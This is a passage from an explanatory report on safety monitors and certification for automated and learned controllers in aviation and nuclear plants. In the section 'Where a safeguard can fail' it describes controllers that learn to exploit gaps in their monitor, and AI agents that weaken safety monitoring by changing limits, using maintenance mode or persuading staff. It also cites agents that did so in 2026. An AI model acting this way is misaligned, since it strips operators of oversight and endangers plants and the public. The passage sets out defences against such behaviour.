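- Allowance for altimeter error: 3 metres

The margin totals 26.5 metres, so the switch has to act at 56.5 metres. At half the descent rate, about 12 metres would be enough, so the monitor has to recalculate the boundary as the rate changes.

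The same calculation shows why a person often cannot be the backup. If someone needed five seconds to notice and take over, the margin would grow to about 215 metres. The drone could not safely descend at that speed below about 245 metres, which would make it useless for close surveys.

The margin is sufficient only if the figures used to calculate it are correct. If a downdraught halved the backup's ability to slow the drone, the stopping distance would double to 36 metres and the drone would drop 15 metres below its limit, even with a perfect altimeter.

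The controller's reliability still matters even with a good backup. If a protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, a controller that needs it to step in once a year will cause an accident about once in 10,000 years, while one that needs it every week will cause an accident about every 190 years.

### Reactors, fighter jets and an empty runway

Designers keep a reactor's protection system separate from its ordinary controls. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When the protection system cuts power to the magnets, the rods fall in within a few seconds, so losing electricity shuts the reactor down instead of disabling the safeguard. An NRC-sponsored study of Westinghouse reactors, using data from 1984 to 1995, estimated that the protection system would fail about twice in every 100,000 times it was needed if no operator helped.

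The US Air Force applied the same idea to a human controller. Since 2014 its F-16 fighters have carried Auto GCAS, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that continuously predicts the path the jet would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. The system compares that path with a stored map of the terrain and takes over from the pilot at about the last moment the manoeuvre would still work.

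In May 2016 a trainee in Arizona passed out while turning at more than 8 g. His jet dived from about 17,000 feet, and his instructor called to him repeatedly to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it up when it was below 9,000 feet and diving at about 650 knots, and the trainee survived. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. The evidence for this is strong, because in several cases the pilot was unconscious and would almost certainly have died without it.

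Auto GCAS's task is easy in some ways because the ground doesn't move, the terrain is mapped in advance, and the jet can avoid it with a single manoeuvre. A pilot is still needed to fly the jet home after it starts climbing.

Garmin's emergency autoland system, which the FAA first certified in 2020, can start when a passenger presses a button or when the aircraft detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It picks an airport based on weather, remaining fuel and runway length, broadcasts the landing plan by radio, lands, and stops on the runway.

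Its first complete use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver lost cabin pressure, and the system switched itself on. It broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, and early news reports repeated this. According to the operator, the two pilots were awake and on oxygen, and chose to leave the system in control because the situation was difficult. The aircraft landed safely.

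One landing shows that the system can do the whole job outside a test, but it cannot establish a failure rate. Autoland is also complex, because a backup that has to finish a flight needs much of a pilot's ability.

### The learning model at Purdue

The July 2026 experiment on Purdue University's reactor, PUR-1, applied this arrangement to a model trained by reinforcement learning. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the team connected the reactor to its digital twin. *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes the twin as a detailed model that can predict the reactor's behaviour. The laboratory had demonstrated digital-twin technology in 2023 and secure communications with a reactor in 2025.

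Chris Ritter, who directs the laboratory's AI division, said that the reactor's own safety controls "always have the final say in this experiment".

The experiment showed that a learned model can make small adjustments to a real reactor's power over a long-distance link while the reactor's ordinary safety system stays in place. The laboratory does not report that the safety system ever intervened, so the experiment is evidence that the controller worked, but not that the safety system could protect the reactor from the controller's errors. The laboratory also does not report how the system handled a delayed or broken connection, which a power plant would have to plan for.

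PUR-1 is forgiving, which makes it a good place to start but also means it lacks most of what makes a power reactor difficult. Even at the 12 kilowatts its current licence allows, the fuel barely warms up, so the controller hardly has to deal with temperature's effect on the chain reaction. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons and complicates power changes at large plants, has little effect. PUR-1 also has no high-pressure steam or turbine.

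The biggest difference between PUR-1 and a large power reactor comes after shutdown. Radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's earlier power, which is less than one kilowatt at PUR-1 and roughly 200 megawatts at a large power reactor. Dropping the rods is therefore almost enough to make PUR-1 safe, but a power station also has to keep removing heat for days.

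### A table of the network's mistakes

Engineers can guard a neural network more tightly if they already know the right answer for every input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this for simplified, open-source versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). The full system uses tables that list the best advice for each encounter with another aircraft. Even a heavily reduced table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a recent flight computer has about half a gigabyte.

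A neural network can learn the table and take up far less space, but it gets some entries wrong. The network was therefore run on every entry, and each mistake was saved, with the correct advice, in a small second table called a safety net. In use, the system checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there.

| | Horizontal system (turn left or right) | Vertical system (climb or descend) |
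|---|---|---|
| Entries in the table | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Entries the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Mistakes the safety net has to hold | About 7,500 | About 800,000 |
| Size of the network and safety net together | 4.8 megabytes | 223 megabytes |

The combined system gives the right advice for every entry, and would do so even with a much worse network, although the safety net would be larger. It answers in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a desktop computer, and ACAS X updates its advice only once a second.

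The guarantee covers only the situations listed in the table. Real encounters can fall between these, so the system rounds each one to the nearest entry. For example, the horizontal table lists 41 bearings to the other aircraft, about nine degrees apart, and the system treats an aircraft between two bearings as if it were at the nearer one. The original tables blend neighbouring entries instead. An earlier safety net, from 2021, had a proof that also covered situations between entries, but for a much narrower set of encounters.

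The simplified horizontal system also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues present their results as a demonstration of the method, and a version for real aircraft would be much larger. They estimate that a table covering the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion entries for each part of the horizontal system, compared with about 54,000 in theirs.

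The method also needs a correct table to check against. Nobody has a list of correct actions for every state of a nuclear plant, let alone for every question that staff might ask a language model. For those uses, engineers have to fall back on a monitor that checks only whether the system stays within its limits.

### Reactors that need no help from operators

American law applies a similar idea to human operators. The plants that may use generally licensed operators under Part 53, because their safety analysis contains no credited human action, are called "self-reliant-mitigation facilities" in the rules. eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* gives five criteria, all of which such a plant has to meet:

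1. It meets the rule's safety limits for accidents without relying on anyone to act.
2. Its risk assessment shows acceptable results for the events analysed, again without human action.
3. The analysis that divides tasks between people and machines gives no person a task that a safety function depends on.
4. Its response to those events relies only on features that no credible human error can disable, whether someone does the wrong thing or fails to do the right one. Nobody should have to operate those features by hand because equipment has failed.
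5. Defence in depth does not depend on any important human action.

The fourth criterion is the most demanding because it covers operators who make things worse as well as operators who are absent. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically and the operators reduced their flow. A plant where operators could reduce essential cooling in this way would not meet the criterion.

These criteria would also make a plant safer under an AI controller, but they are not enough, because the fourth refers to credible *human* errors. An analyst might reasonably assume that a person will press one wrong button, or several in a few minutes. A faulty program could send wrong commands to every pump and valve it controls within a second, and repeat them whenever the equipment began to recover. An applicant who wanted to use an AI controller would have to show that the safety features could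 withstand that as well.

### The Part 57 proposal

On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed a further set of rules, Part 57, for very small reactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) would require applicants to describe any features for remote monitoring, remote operation or autonomous operation. The NRC hopes to decide on an operating licence within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application.

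According to *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026), a briefing for the NRC's safety advisers, a reactor could contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium to qualify. A severe accident also could not expose anyone outside the site's restricted area to more than 1 rem of radiation. That is a little more than the average American receives from all sources in a year and a half, and about a thousand times the average dose people near Three Mile Island received from the accident there. The reactor would also need passive cooling after shutdown and a chain reaction that naturally slows as power rises.

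If the plant could stay within 1 rem without any operator action, the NRC would class it as "operator-independent". The company could then train and examine its own operators, and would send the NRC a list of their names once a year. At other plants, operators would still need individual licences and an NRC-approved examination.

The dose test could make the controller almost irrelevant to public safety. Applicants may base the test on a "maximum hypothetical accident", in which they assume a severe release of radioactive material regardless of how likely it is. If the dose from that release is acceptable, it does not matter whether a person, a program or an earthquake started the accident.

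They may also use a "maximum credible accident", which is limited to events that could plausibly happen at that plant. Someone then has to decide what the controller could plausibly do, which again requires predicting how a learned model will behave, and that is difficult.

Limiting the public's radiation dose also doesn't prevent other losses. A controller could ruin an expensive reactor or cut off a remote town's heat in winter without exceeding the 1-rem limit. Power Magazine reports that Part 57 could allow one licensed operator to oversee a whole fleet. If the reactors shared the same control software, one bad update could shut them all down at once, and a single operator would have to respond.

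The attorneys general of nine states, including New Mexico and California, and the District of Columbia criticised the proposal in *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026). They call many of the designs largely untested and object that applicants could choose their own definitions, design standards and quality-assurance programmes. They want the NRC to set explicit technical requirements for each type of reactor and fuel, and to slow down if it does not yet know enough to set them.

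This criticism is aimed at the whole proposal, but it matters for autonomous operation because the case for relaxing the rules on operators depends on the calculated dose. If the applicant chooses the method and gets the dose wrong, there may be nobody at the site to notice that the reactor is not behaving as predicted.

The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports the general approach, focuses on what happens after a licence is granted. Its *Part 57* argues that remote and autonomous operation changes how people detect, diagnose and correct problems. The institute asks how a company would show, throughout a plant's life, that operators are still not needed. The NRC does not plan to station full-time inspectors at these plants, and the institute wants it to explain what would replace them. The institute also points out that the NRC left some of these freedoms out of Part 53,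 although companies could apply to license the same reactors under either set of rules.

The institute's questions are more specific than the states' and harder to answer with a calculation. A plant can be operator-independent when it opens but lose that independence after years of corrosion, modifications and software updates. At today's plants, on-site staff often find such changes.

Public comments on the proposed Part 57 closed on 15 June. The NRC had specifically asked for views on remote and autonomous operation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. A presidential order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule, but NRC staff estimated in May that they would publish it on 1 December. On 22 October the NRC finalised a different rule, about using test data from government reactor projects. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline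 Licensing* (2026) describes this as the first major change to the NRC's reactor rules completed under the order, so Part 57 was still a proposal then. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

The NRC is also still working out what autonomous operation means. Morrow and Hughes Green explain that the NRC's May research letter on autonomous reactors, RIL 2026-02, defines "autonomy" and "autonomous operations". Idaho National Laboratory's earlier survey, *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, looked at designs ranging from highly automated to fully autonomous.

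The definition of "autonomous" will affect what evidence applicants have to provide. The word could describe a reactor that runs unattended on fixed rules, or one where a learned model decides what to do. Reviewers can read fixed rules in advance, but for a learned model they would have to rely much more on the safeguards around it.

### Where a safeguard can fail

A monitor protects only against hazards that somebody thought of. Auto GCAS will pull a jet away from a mountain but not away from another aircraft. A controller can also do damage while staying inside every limit. For example, a model might keep a reactor's power steady by moving a control rod thousands of times a day, until the drive mechanism wears out.

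The backup also needs a safe state that it can bring the system to. A train can usually stop, and a reactor can shut down if its cooling continues. An aircraft has no such state until it is on the ground. It can reach fewer runways as it burns fuel, and over an ocean the nearest one may be hours away. If the backup is a person, they may be out of practice after years of watching the automation.

A monitor can fail together with the controller it checks if both rely on the same false reading, or if one cause disables several sensors. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, for a check flight. Workers had rinsed the aircraft with water a few days earlier without properly protecting its three angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the flight, jamming them at almost the same angle. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was working,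 because its readings differed from those of the other two.

The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check that the automatic stall protection worked. The protection failed because the computers could not detect how steep the angle had become. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people aboard. The crew had flown to the edge of the safe region because they expected the safeguard to stop them there.

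**Nuisance trips.** A monitor that acts early enough to prevent every accident will sometimes act when nothing is wrong. If a controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor intervenes needlessly once in 100 hours, there will be about a hundred false interventions for every real one. People who see mostly false interventions may stop trusting the monitor or switch it off. Christensen and colleagues note that the current collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, often gives false alerts that add to pilots' work.

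A needless intervention can also be dangerous. On Qantas Flight 72, computers meant to protect the aircraft acted on false readings and injured more than 100 people. Because of this risk, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. The system will therefore fail to prevent some accidents, but pilots who leave it on are safer than they would be with a stricter system that they turned off.

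Training can produce a controller that behaves as if it were looking for ways around its monitor, which a conventional controller does not do. If the monitor's interventions carry no penalty during training, the controller may learn to fly straight at the safety boundary and rely on the backup. Engineers can discourage this by penalising each intervention, but the controller might then learn to avoid triggering the monitor instead of avoiding the danger, for example by exploiting a gap in what the sensors measure.

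An AI agent with access to a plant's computers could weaken the safety monitor more directly, by changing its limits, putting a channel into maintenance mode or recommending that a test be postponed. It could do this without a hostile motive. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own safety monitoring in 2026 had taken routine instructions as permission to do so.

Nuclear engineers already have good defences against an AI system tampering directly with a protection system. They can connect the protection system to other computers through a one-way link, which sends readings out but physically cannot carry commands back in. They can also require a person to turn a key in a locked cabinet before anyone changes a limit. These measures do not stop an AI assistant from persuading the person with the key. If the assistant also writes the maintenance schedule or the calibration procedure, staff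 could weaken the safeguard by following its advice, so someone who does not depend on the same assistant needs to check those documents.

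## Certifying components that learn from data

A separate safeguard works only if something simpler than the controller can detect the controller's errors, which is not always possible. Suppose an aircraft has to land at small airfields that have no radio landing beacons. A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera to locate the runway and estimate how far the aircraft has drifted from its centreline. If the network mistakes a straight road for the runway, a monitor that checks height and speed will not detect the error, because both will be normal for a landing. Either a second system has to find the runway independently, or somebody has to certify the network itself.

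EASA, the European aviation regulator, used a landing-guidance system from the company Daedalean as one of the worked examples in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning.

### Where software certification breaks down

Much of ordinary certification still applies to the landing system. Engineers can ask what happens if it steers towards a road, rate the result as catastrophic and plan a backup. The program that runs the network is ordinary code, which testers can check against DO-178C. But that program does little more than multiply and add. The system's response to a picture depends on the numbers the program multiplies by, called weights. There may be 20 million of them, and the system learns their values during training.

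DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, which they can't do with a network's weights. For example, a runway detector might be required to report no runway when none is in view. No group of weights does that job alone, since nearly all of them contribute to every answer. The rule against unexplained code is just as hard to apply. A network might have learned to look for two parallel rows of lights, which helps at night but could also make it mistake a lit motorway for a runway. No requirement calls for that behaviour, and engineers can't reliably find it by reading the weights.

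Structural coverage has the opposite problem of being too easy for the network to pass. Running the network on one photograph executes practically every statement in the program, which is the coverage that level C requires. Some researchers have proposed instead counting how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing this count produced tests that caught fewer defects.

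Luettig and colleagues trace these difficulties to the way training data specify the network's behaviour. People mark the runway in each training picture, but on some runways the first few hundred metres of tarmac are closed to landing aircraft. If the marking instructions don't mention this, the network will learn to aim for the wrong place and will still pass every test that uses pictures marked the same way. This is a requirements error, as in the 737 MAX crashes, but it is in the marking instructions, which a software reviewer would not normally check.

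### How EASA sorts AI systems

EASA has the most detailed plan for certifying components that learn from data. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by what is left for people to do.

| Level | What the AI does | In the landing example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts the camera footage after the flight |
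| 1 | Helps a person to take in information or decide | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers the approach while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Lands with nobody in the cockpit |

The level doesn't measure danger, since a pilot in fog might follow a level 1 outline into a hillside. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how heavily people rely on the output. It applies the same idea to AI tools that aviation companies use on the ground. A tool needs its own approval if people act on its output unchecked in safety-related work, but may not if somebody fully and independently checks that output.

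### Describing the conditions

The developer first has to state the operating domain, which for the landing system might include visibility above 3 kilometres, any light level, and a dry or wet runway. A list of ranges like this can include combinations of conditions that are missing from the recordings. For example, the recordings might include wet runways by day and dry ones by night, but no wet runways at night, when the lights reflect off the water.

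The method that Christensen and colleagues propose for building the domain from recorded data is meant to leave such gaps out. Each recorded condition gets a score that is 1 at that exact condition and falls towards 0 as conditions become less similar. For a new condition, the scores from all N recordings combine as

α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N)

If two recordings score 0.5 and 0.4 for similarity to tonight's conditions and the rest score 0, α is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Tonight's conditions count as inside the domain if α reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using acceptable recordings they held back, so that it wrongly excludes at most a small, chosen share of them. If they know a condition is unacceptable, the method makes scores drop faster with distance from nearby recordings until that condition falls outside the domain.

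### Data that cover the domain

EASA wants training and test data to be complete, covering the whole domain, and representative, with conditions appearing about as often as they do in service. These aims can conflict. If snow lies on one runway in 500, a representative set of 10,000 approaches contains only about 20 with snow, which is too few for training or testing. Developers then have to collect extra approaches with snow and account for the added data when they calculate the system's overall failure rate.

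The amount of data needed for completeness grows quickly with the number of conditions. Five conditions, each divided into ten bands, make 100,000 combinations, so ten pictures of each would total a million. Many combinations never occur, but someone has to justify leaving them out.

The test data must also be separate from the training data, which is easy to get wrong with video. A two-minute approach filmed at 30 frames a second produces 3,600 pictures that are nearly the same. If developers shuffle the frames before splitting them into training and test sets, the test set will contain near-copies of pictures the network was trained on. To avoid this, they need to put all the frames from a flight, and preferably from an airport, in the same set.

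### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Design runs down one side, from requirements to code, and testing runs back up the other. In 2021, as Aviation Today (2021) reported, EASA proposed a W for machine learning, with an extra descent and climb for what it called "learning assurance". For the landing network, the steps would be roughly:

1. Set the requirements for the network, including its operating domain and the data it needs.
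2. Collect the pictures, mark the runways and divide the pictures into separate sets.
3. Choose a network design and a training method, and train the network.
4. Check the trained network on pictures that played no part in its training.
5. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. Check the converted network again, on that computer.
7. Have someone independent review the data and the learning process, and test the result against the requirements from step 1.

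Step 6 is needed because the network installed on the aircraft differs slightly from the trained one. Engineers often round the weights to save memory, which can change the network's output in borderline cases.

Much of the evidence in the W concerns generalisation, which is how well the network does on pictures it has never seen. A textbook formula shows why good results on the training pictures prove so little. If training could have produced any of H different networks, and it used n independent pictures, then with confidence 1 − δ the true error rate exceeds the one seen in training by at most

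√((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Twenty million weights of 8 bits each allow 2^160,000,000 networks. With a million training pictures, the limit is about 7.4, or 740 percentage points, which is useless. If developers instead finish the network and test it once on a million fresh pictures, H is 1 because only one network remains, and the limit falls to 0.15 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence. That limit no longer holds if developers keep adjusting the network until it does well on the fresh pictures. Even 0.15 points is far too coarse for a catastrophic failure, for the reasons that apply to any statistical test.

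Robustness is a separate property. A robust network gives nearly the same answer when the picture changes slightly, for example because of glare, a raindrop on the lens or a failed row of pixels. EASA funded the MLEAP research project to find practical ways to measure generalisation, robustness and the completeness of data. In late 2024, Luettig and colleagues still listed generalisation as an open research question.

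### What EASA asks about the people

EASA states that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also wants applicants to show that the person's role is realistic, both in normal operation and when things go wrong, and to plan for alerts, explanations, override and training.

For the landing system at level 2, the pilot needs early warning when the network's output is uncertain, so the network must be able to detect that uncertainty. A warning at 60 metres leaves a few seconds to look up, find the real runway and decide whether to climb away. A written explanation of the network's reasoning would be useless at that moment, though an investigator might want one afterwards. EASA therefore treats explanations for a system's users separately from those for developers and investigators.

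### From guidance to rules

EASA's concept papers are guidance rather than law. EASA uses them to tell applicants what it is likely to ask, and can apply them to individual projects. The 2024 paper covered only machine learning at levels 1 and 2. In it, EASA noted that high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards AI built from explicit rules and knowledge.

In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue, which adds level 3 AI, reinforcement learning, and rule-based "symbolic" AI. Comments closed on 12 August.

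The binding rules are at an earlier stage. Under the EU's AI Act, aviation law is to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA responded with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment published on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, meant to support first the areas of aviation named in the Act and possibly others later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal also encourages controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. The public had three months to comment.

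NPA 2025-07 is a general framework. A second proposal, due in 2026, is supposed to write it into the rules for each part of aviation, as Unmanned Airspace and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explain. EASA's September 2026 paper lists only the first proposal, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes the work on individual areas as still under way around then. Until that work is finished, a company with a landing network has a good idea of what EASA wants but no settled rule to comply with. EASA's plan allows until 2027 for this phase, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

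Work on certification documents has moved faster than the use of AI in aircraft. Luettig and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that no commercial aircraft contained an AI component, even in its entertainment system. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first AI system to warn pilots when they are likely to run off the end of the runway, and the next to detect other aircraft. Both would start by giving advice.

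### The FAA and a shared standard

Luettig and colleagues explain that the FAA works closely with applicants on individual projects to gain experience before it writes guidance, while EASA sets broad objectives and refines them as companies try them on less critical systems.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stops changing before installation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and so needs a different kind of assurance. The roadmap also warns against describing AI as if it were a person. It sets out planned work but does not give applicants a method of compliance.

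With NASA, the FAA also supported a more flexible approach called Overarching Properties. An applicant may propose any method that establishes three things:

- **Intent.** The stated behaviour is what people really need. "Find the runway" is not enough if the runway is closed and marked with a large X.
- **Correctness.** The system does what its developers stated, in the conditions they can foresee.
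- **Innocuity.** Anything in the system that the stated behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect. The habit of noticing parallel lights would come under this.

Luettig and colleagues tried both approaches on their experimental system for identifying an aircraft's lights. They met EASA's main development objectives, but many of the others did not apply because EASA had written them for systems that work with a human user. Using the Overarching Properties, they found several ways in which the argument for the network could be wrong. The two methods seem to complement each other, since developers can use EASA's to decide what work to do and the Overarching Properties to examine whether that work proves anything.

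Neither specifies exactly what evidence is enough. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a standard to do that, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It starts with less critical uses and with supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for each training example. It treats the network, the ordinary software around it and the hardware as one unit, which makes it easier to fit into the existing standards. The committee was still writing it in November 2024. EASA's September 2026 summary does not mention a finished version, though it covers only EASA's own documents.

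### Proving things about small networks

For some networks, mathematics can replace testing. Many networks are built from neurons that output max(0, x), so each neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input unchanged. Once we know which neurons are on, the network is a set of linear equations, and a computer can find its largest possible output exactly.

Suppose a tiny steering network takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, x, between 0 and 1. It has two neurons, and its steering command is y:

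h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), y = h₁ − h₂

The requirement is that y never exceeds 0.5. A quick check of ranges fails to prove it. The first neuron can reach 1 and the second can be 0, so y might be as large as 1. Splitting the problem solves it:

- If x is at most 0.5, the second neuron is off, so y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is more than 0.5, both neurons are on, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

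Formal verification covers every possible input, including the infinitely many that no tester would try. But each neuron can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification tools reduce the work by showing that most neurons cannot switch within the range of interest.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford tried to prove properties of 45 experimental neural networks, each with 300 neurons, that compress the advice tables of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. They proved some properties and ran out of time on others. They also found an encounter in which one network broke a rule it was supposed to follow. Random tests can easily miss such rare faults.

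Tools have since proved narrow facts about networks with millions of weights, but a network that reads a runway camera is also hard to verify because its inputs are hard to specify. ACAS Xu's inputs are a few physical quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can write "whenever the other aircraft is directly ahead and closing" as a range of numbers. A one-megapixel colour picture has three million inputs, and nobody can write down which combinations of them are pictures of a runway. A tool can prove that the answer hardly changes if every pixel in a given photograph becomes up to 2 per cent brighter or darker, but not that the network will recognise the runway in new photographs. Proofs that assume exact arithmetic can also fail on real computers, which round their results, as Kai Jia and Martin Rinard demonstrated in 2020.

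### Two networks for level C

Developers can also design the system so that no network has to meet the hardest requirements. Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich did this in 2023 for a system that reads airport signs in camera images. They had already argued that one network could meet level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage and little evidence about how the code works internally. They then used two dissimilar networks to reach level C. Existing aviation standards allow this when the system would fail only if two independent parts both failed.

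This is a research demonstration, and no regulator has certified the system. It shows that level C, for failures that could injure people but should not kill them, may be possible without a new theory of neural networks. The main weakness is that the two networks may not fail independently. Even with different designs, both can fail on the same dirty sign if neither learned from pictures of dirty signs, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Separate training data would help more than a different design. If the landing network's failure could be catastrophic, it would need level A, and the same approach would then require at least level B from each network.

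### The nuclear regulators' position

In their 2024 principles, the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) focus less on examining the inside of a network than on the system around it. They recommend the simplest technology that will do the job. Where that has to be AI, they suggest using conventional equipment to limit what it can do. If every output within those limits is safe, safety does not depend on the network working correctly.

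For example, a learned model might choose a reactor's power level while ordinary software rejects any level outside 90 to 100 per cent or any change faster than 1 per cent a minute. This check works well when safe outputs form a simple range. It would not help the landing network, where an output of "two metres left" is safe on one approach and fatal on another.

The three regulators distinguish between serious uses of AI by whether people have time to check the output. They have time when AI helps to design safety equipment, and the output needs a thorough check before anyone acts on it. They don't have time with AI-optimised control and protection algorithms, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to deal with its failure. The regulators expect that AI would be very hard to justify where nothing else could prevent the consequences of its failure.

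They also warn about moving a model from one job to another. For example, a plant might reuse a camera system that detects fires in an ordinary building in a room full of safety equipment. The room may have different lighting, steam or machinery, and the developers may have built the system to a lower standard because the first job mattered less.

No standard covers an AI adviser in a control room. The regulators suggest that the plant start from the existing standards for control rooms and software, list where they don't fit, and find a way to address each gap.

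The NRC says it examined its own regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides in an assessment that began in June 2023 and appeared in October 2024. It found them "generally sufficient" for AI, though clearer guidance might help in some areas. This is plausible as a statement about the law, because many NRC rules specify what equipment must achieve but not how. But a rule that requires reliable equipment does not establish how an applicant can show that a network is reliable. For high-consequence uses, the existing framework may be sufficient mainly as grounds for the NRC to reject an application.

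In an opinion article in Fierce Network, Stephen Saunders argues that the NRC has since moved towards treating AI as a separate regulatory problem. He cites the agency's research and workshops, and calls the change significant but "not a complete reversal". The NRC does not announce such a change in its own account, and its page calling the framework generally sufficient has a review date of 5 November 2026. Some of the activity is older than the article implies, since the research programme began in the 2020 fiscal year, and the agency could be studying gaps without having changed its view of the rules.

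Saunders makes a stronger point about the NRC's capacity. Assessing gaps that depend on the particular application takes specialists, but the administration has proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8 per cent and removing nearly 200 posts.

According to NRC's *Super Intelligence*, the agency replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. The new term covers the same technologies.

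### What AI does in American plants

These certification questions mostly don't arise for the AI that has spread through American nuclear plants, because it finds documents and gives advice. Patel (2026), in *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?*, writes that the industry has decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance, and that the difficulty is finding the right item. The NIVA assistant is meant to help with that search.

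EASA's rule for ground tools does not apply to nuclear plants, but it offers a useful test of how much evidence a tool needs. If an engineer asks NIVA for the procedure on a leaking valve, opens the document and follows it, they will probably notice if the search returned the wrong one. If they read only a summary, they may not notice a missing step. The second use needs much stronger evidence, even though the software is the same. A search can also miss a crucial report, and opening the documents it did find will not reveal the omission.

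### A language model that moves control rods

Researchers have begun to test language models in a more direct role. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) retrained a small general language model (360 million weights) to change a simulated reactor's power. They hope for a "foundation model" that engineers could adapt to many reactors instead of designing a controller for each.

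The simulated reactor had two groups of control rods, called banks. Given the current power and a target, the model wrote six numbers, which set the position, timing and speed of each bank. Training had two stages. The model first learned what valid rod commands look like, without any power figures, and then learned which commands produce which changes in power. A model trained without the first stage succeeded in only 0.3 per cent of runs.

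They tested each version on 2,000 new simulated runs and measured how close the final power came to the target.

| Training examples | Within 1% | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

More data clearly helped. The best version moved only one bank in 96 per cent of runs, although both moved in 40 per cent of its training examples. Lee and colleagues compare this with the habits of human operators.

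The best version still missed by more than 5 per cent in 53 runs, nearly all of them small power changes in which it moved both banks at once. Lee and colleagues suggest that it uses this harder manoeuvre only when necessary, but a change of less than 10 per cent seems unlikely to need both banks, and the manoeuvre worked in only 23 of 75 attempts. They also give the worst error as under 2 per cent, which cannot be right if 53 runs missed by more than 5 per cent.

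The task was also much simpler than running a reactor. The model gave one command and received no feedback on the result, whereas an ordinary controller continuously measures and corrects the power. The comparison controllers received no feedback either, and the better one, a simple formula with six settings, came within 5 per cent in 75.8 per cent of runs. The result therefore does not show that the model would beat a real plant controller, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test faulty sensors, damaged equipment or abnormal conditions.

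All these runs began with the rods in the same position. The researchers trained another version on two starting positions, with the roles of the banks reversed in the second. Its error was within 5 per cent in 99.6 per cent of runs from the original position but in only 90.3 per cent of runs from the other, where the worst error was 21.2 per cent. This is a small example of the operating-domain problem, because a change that an operator would consider routine brought back large errors that had not appeared in the first test.

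Two thousand runs without an error above 10 per cent show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that such errors occur in no more than about one run in 670. Lee and colleagues present the model as a possible part of a larger system with monitors and other layers of defence, and do not claim that it is safe to install.

### Can a general-purpose model be narrowed?

Bloomfield and Rushby object that a general-purpose model has no stated job or known surroundings until someone installs it, so its developer cannot define an operating domain or decide what data would be representative. This problem arises before any question about weights or test pictures. The landing network does have a stated job and known surroundings, even though its inner workings are obscure.

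The usual reply is that nobody needs to certify the model alone, just as the FAA does not certify software alone. A plant could choose one job for the model, restrict its inputs and outputs, and assess the whole arrangement as its own system. The rod-control model supports this reply. It began as a general language model, but after retraining it takes in power levels and puts out six numbers, and simple software can reject any command the rods could not carry out. Engineers can state its function and operating environment as easily as those of a conventional controller.

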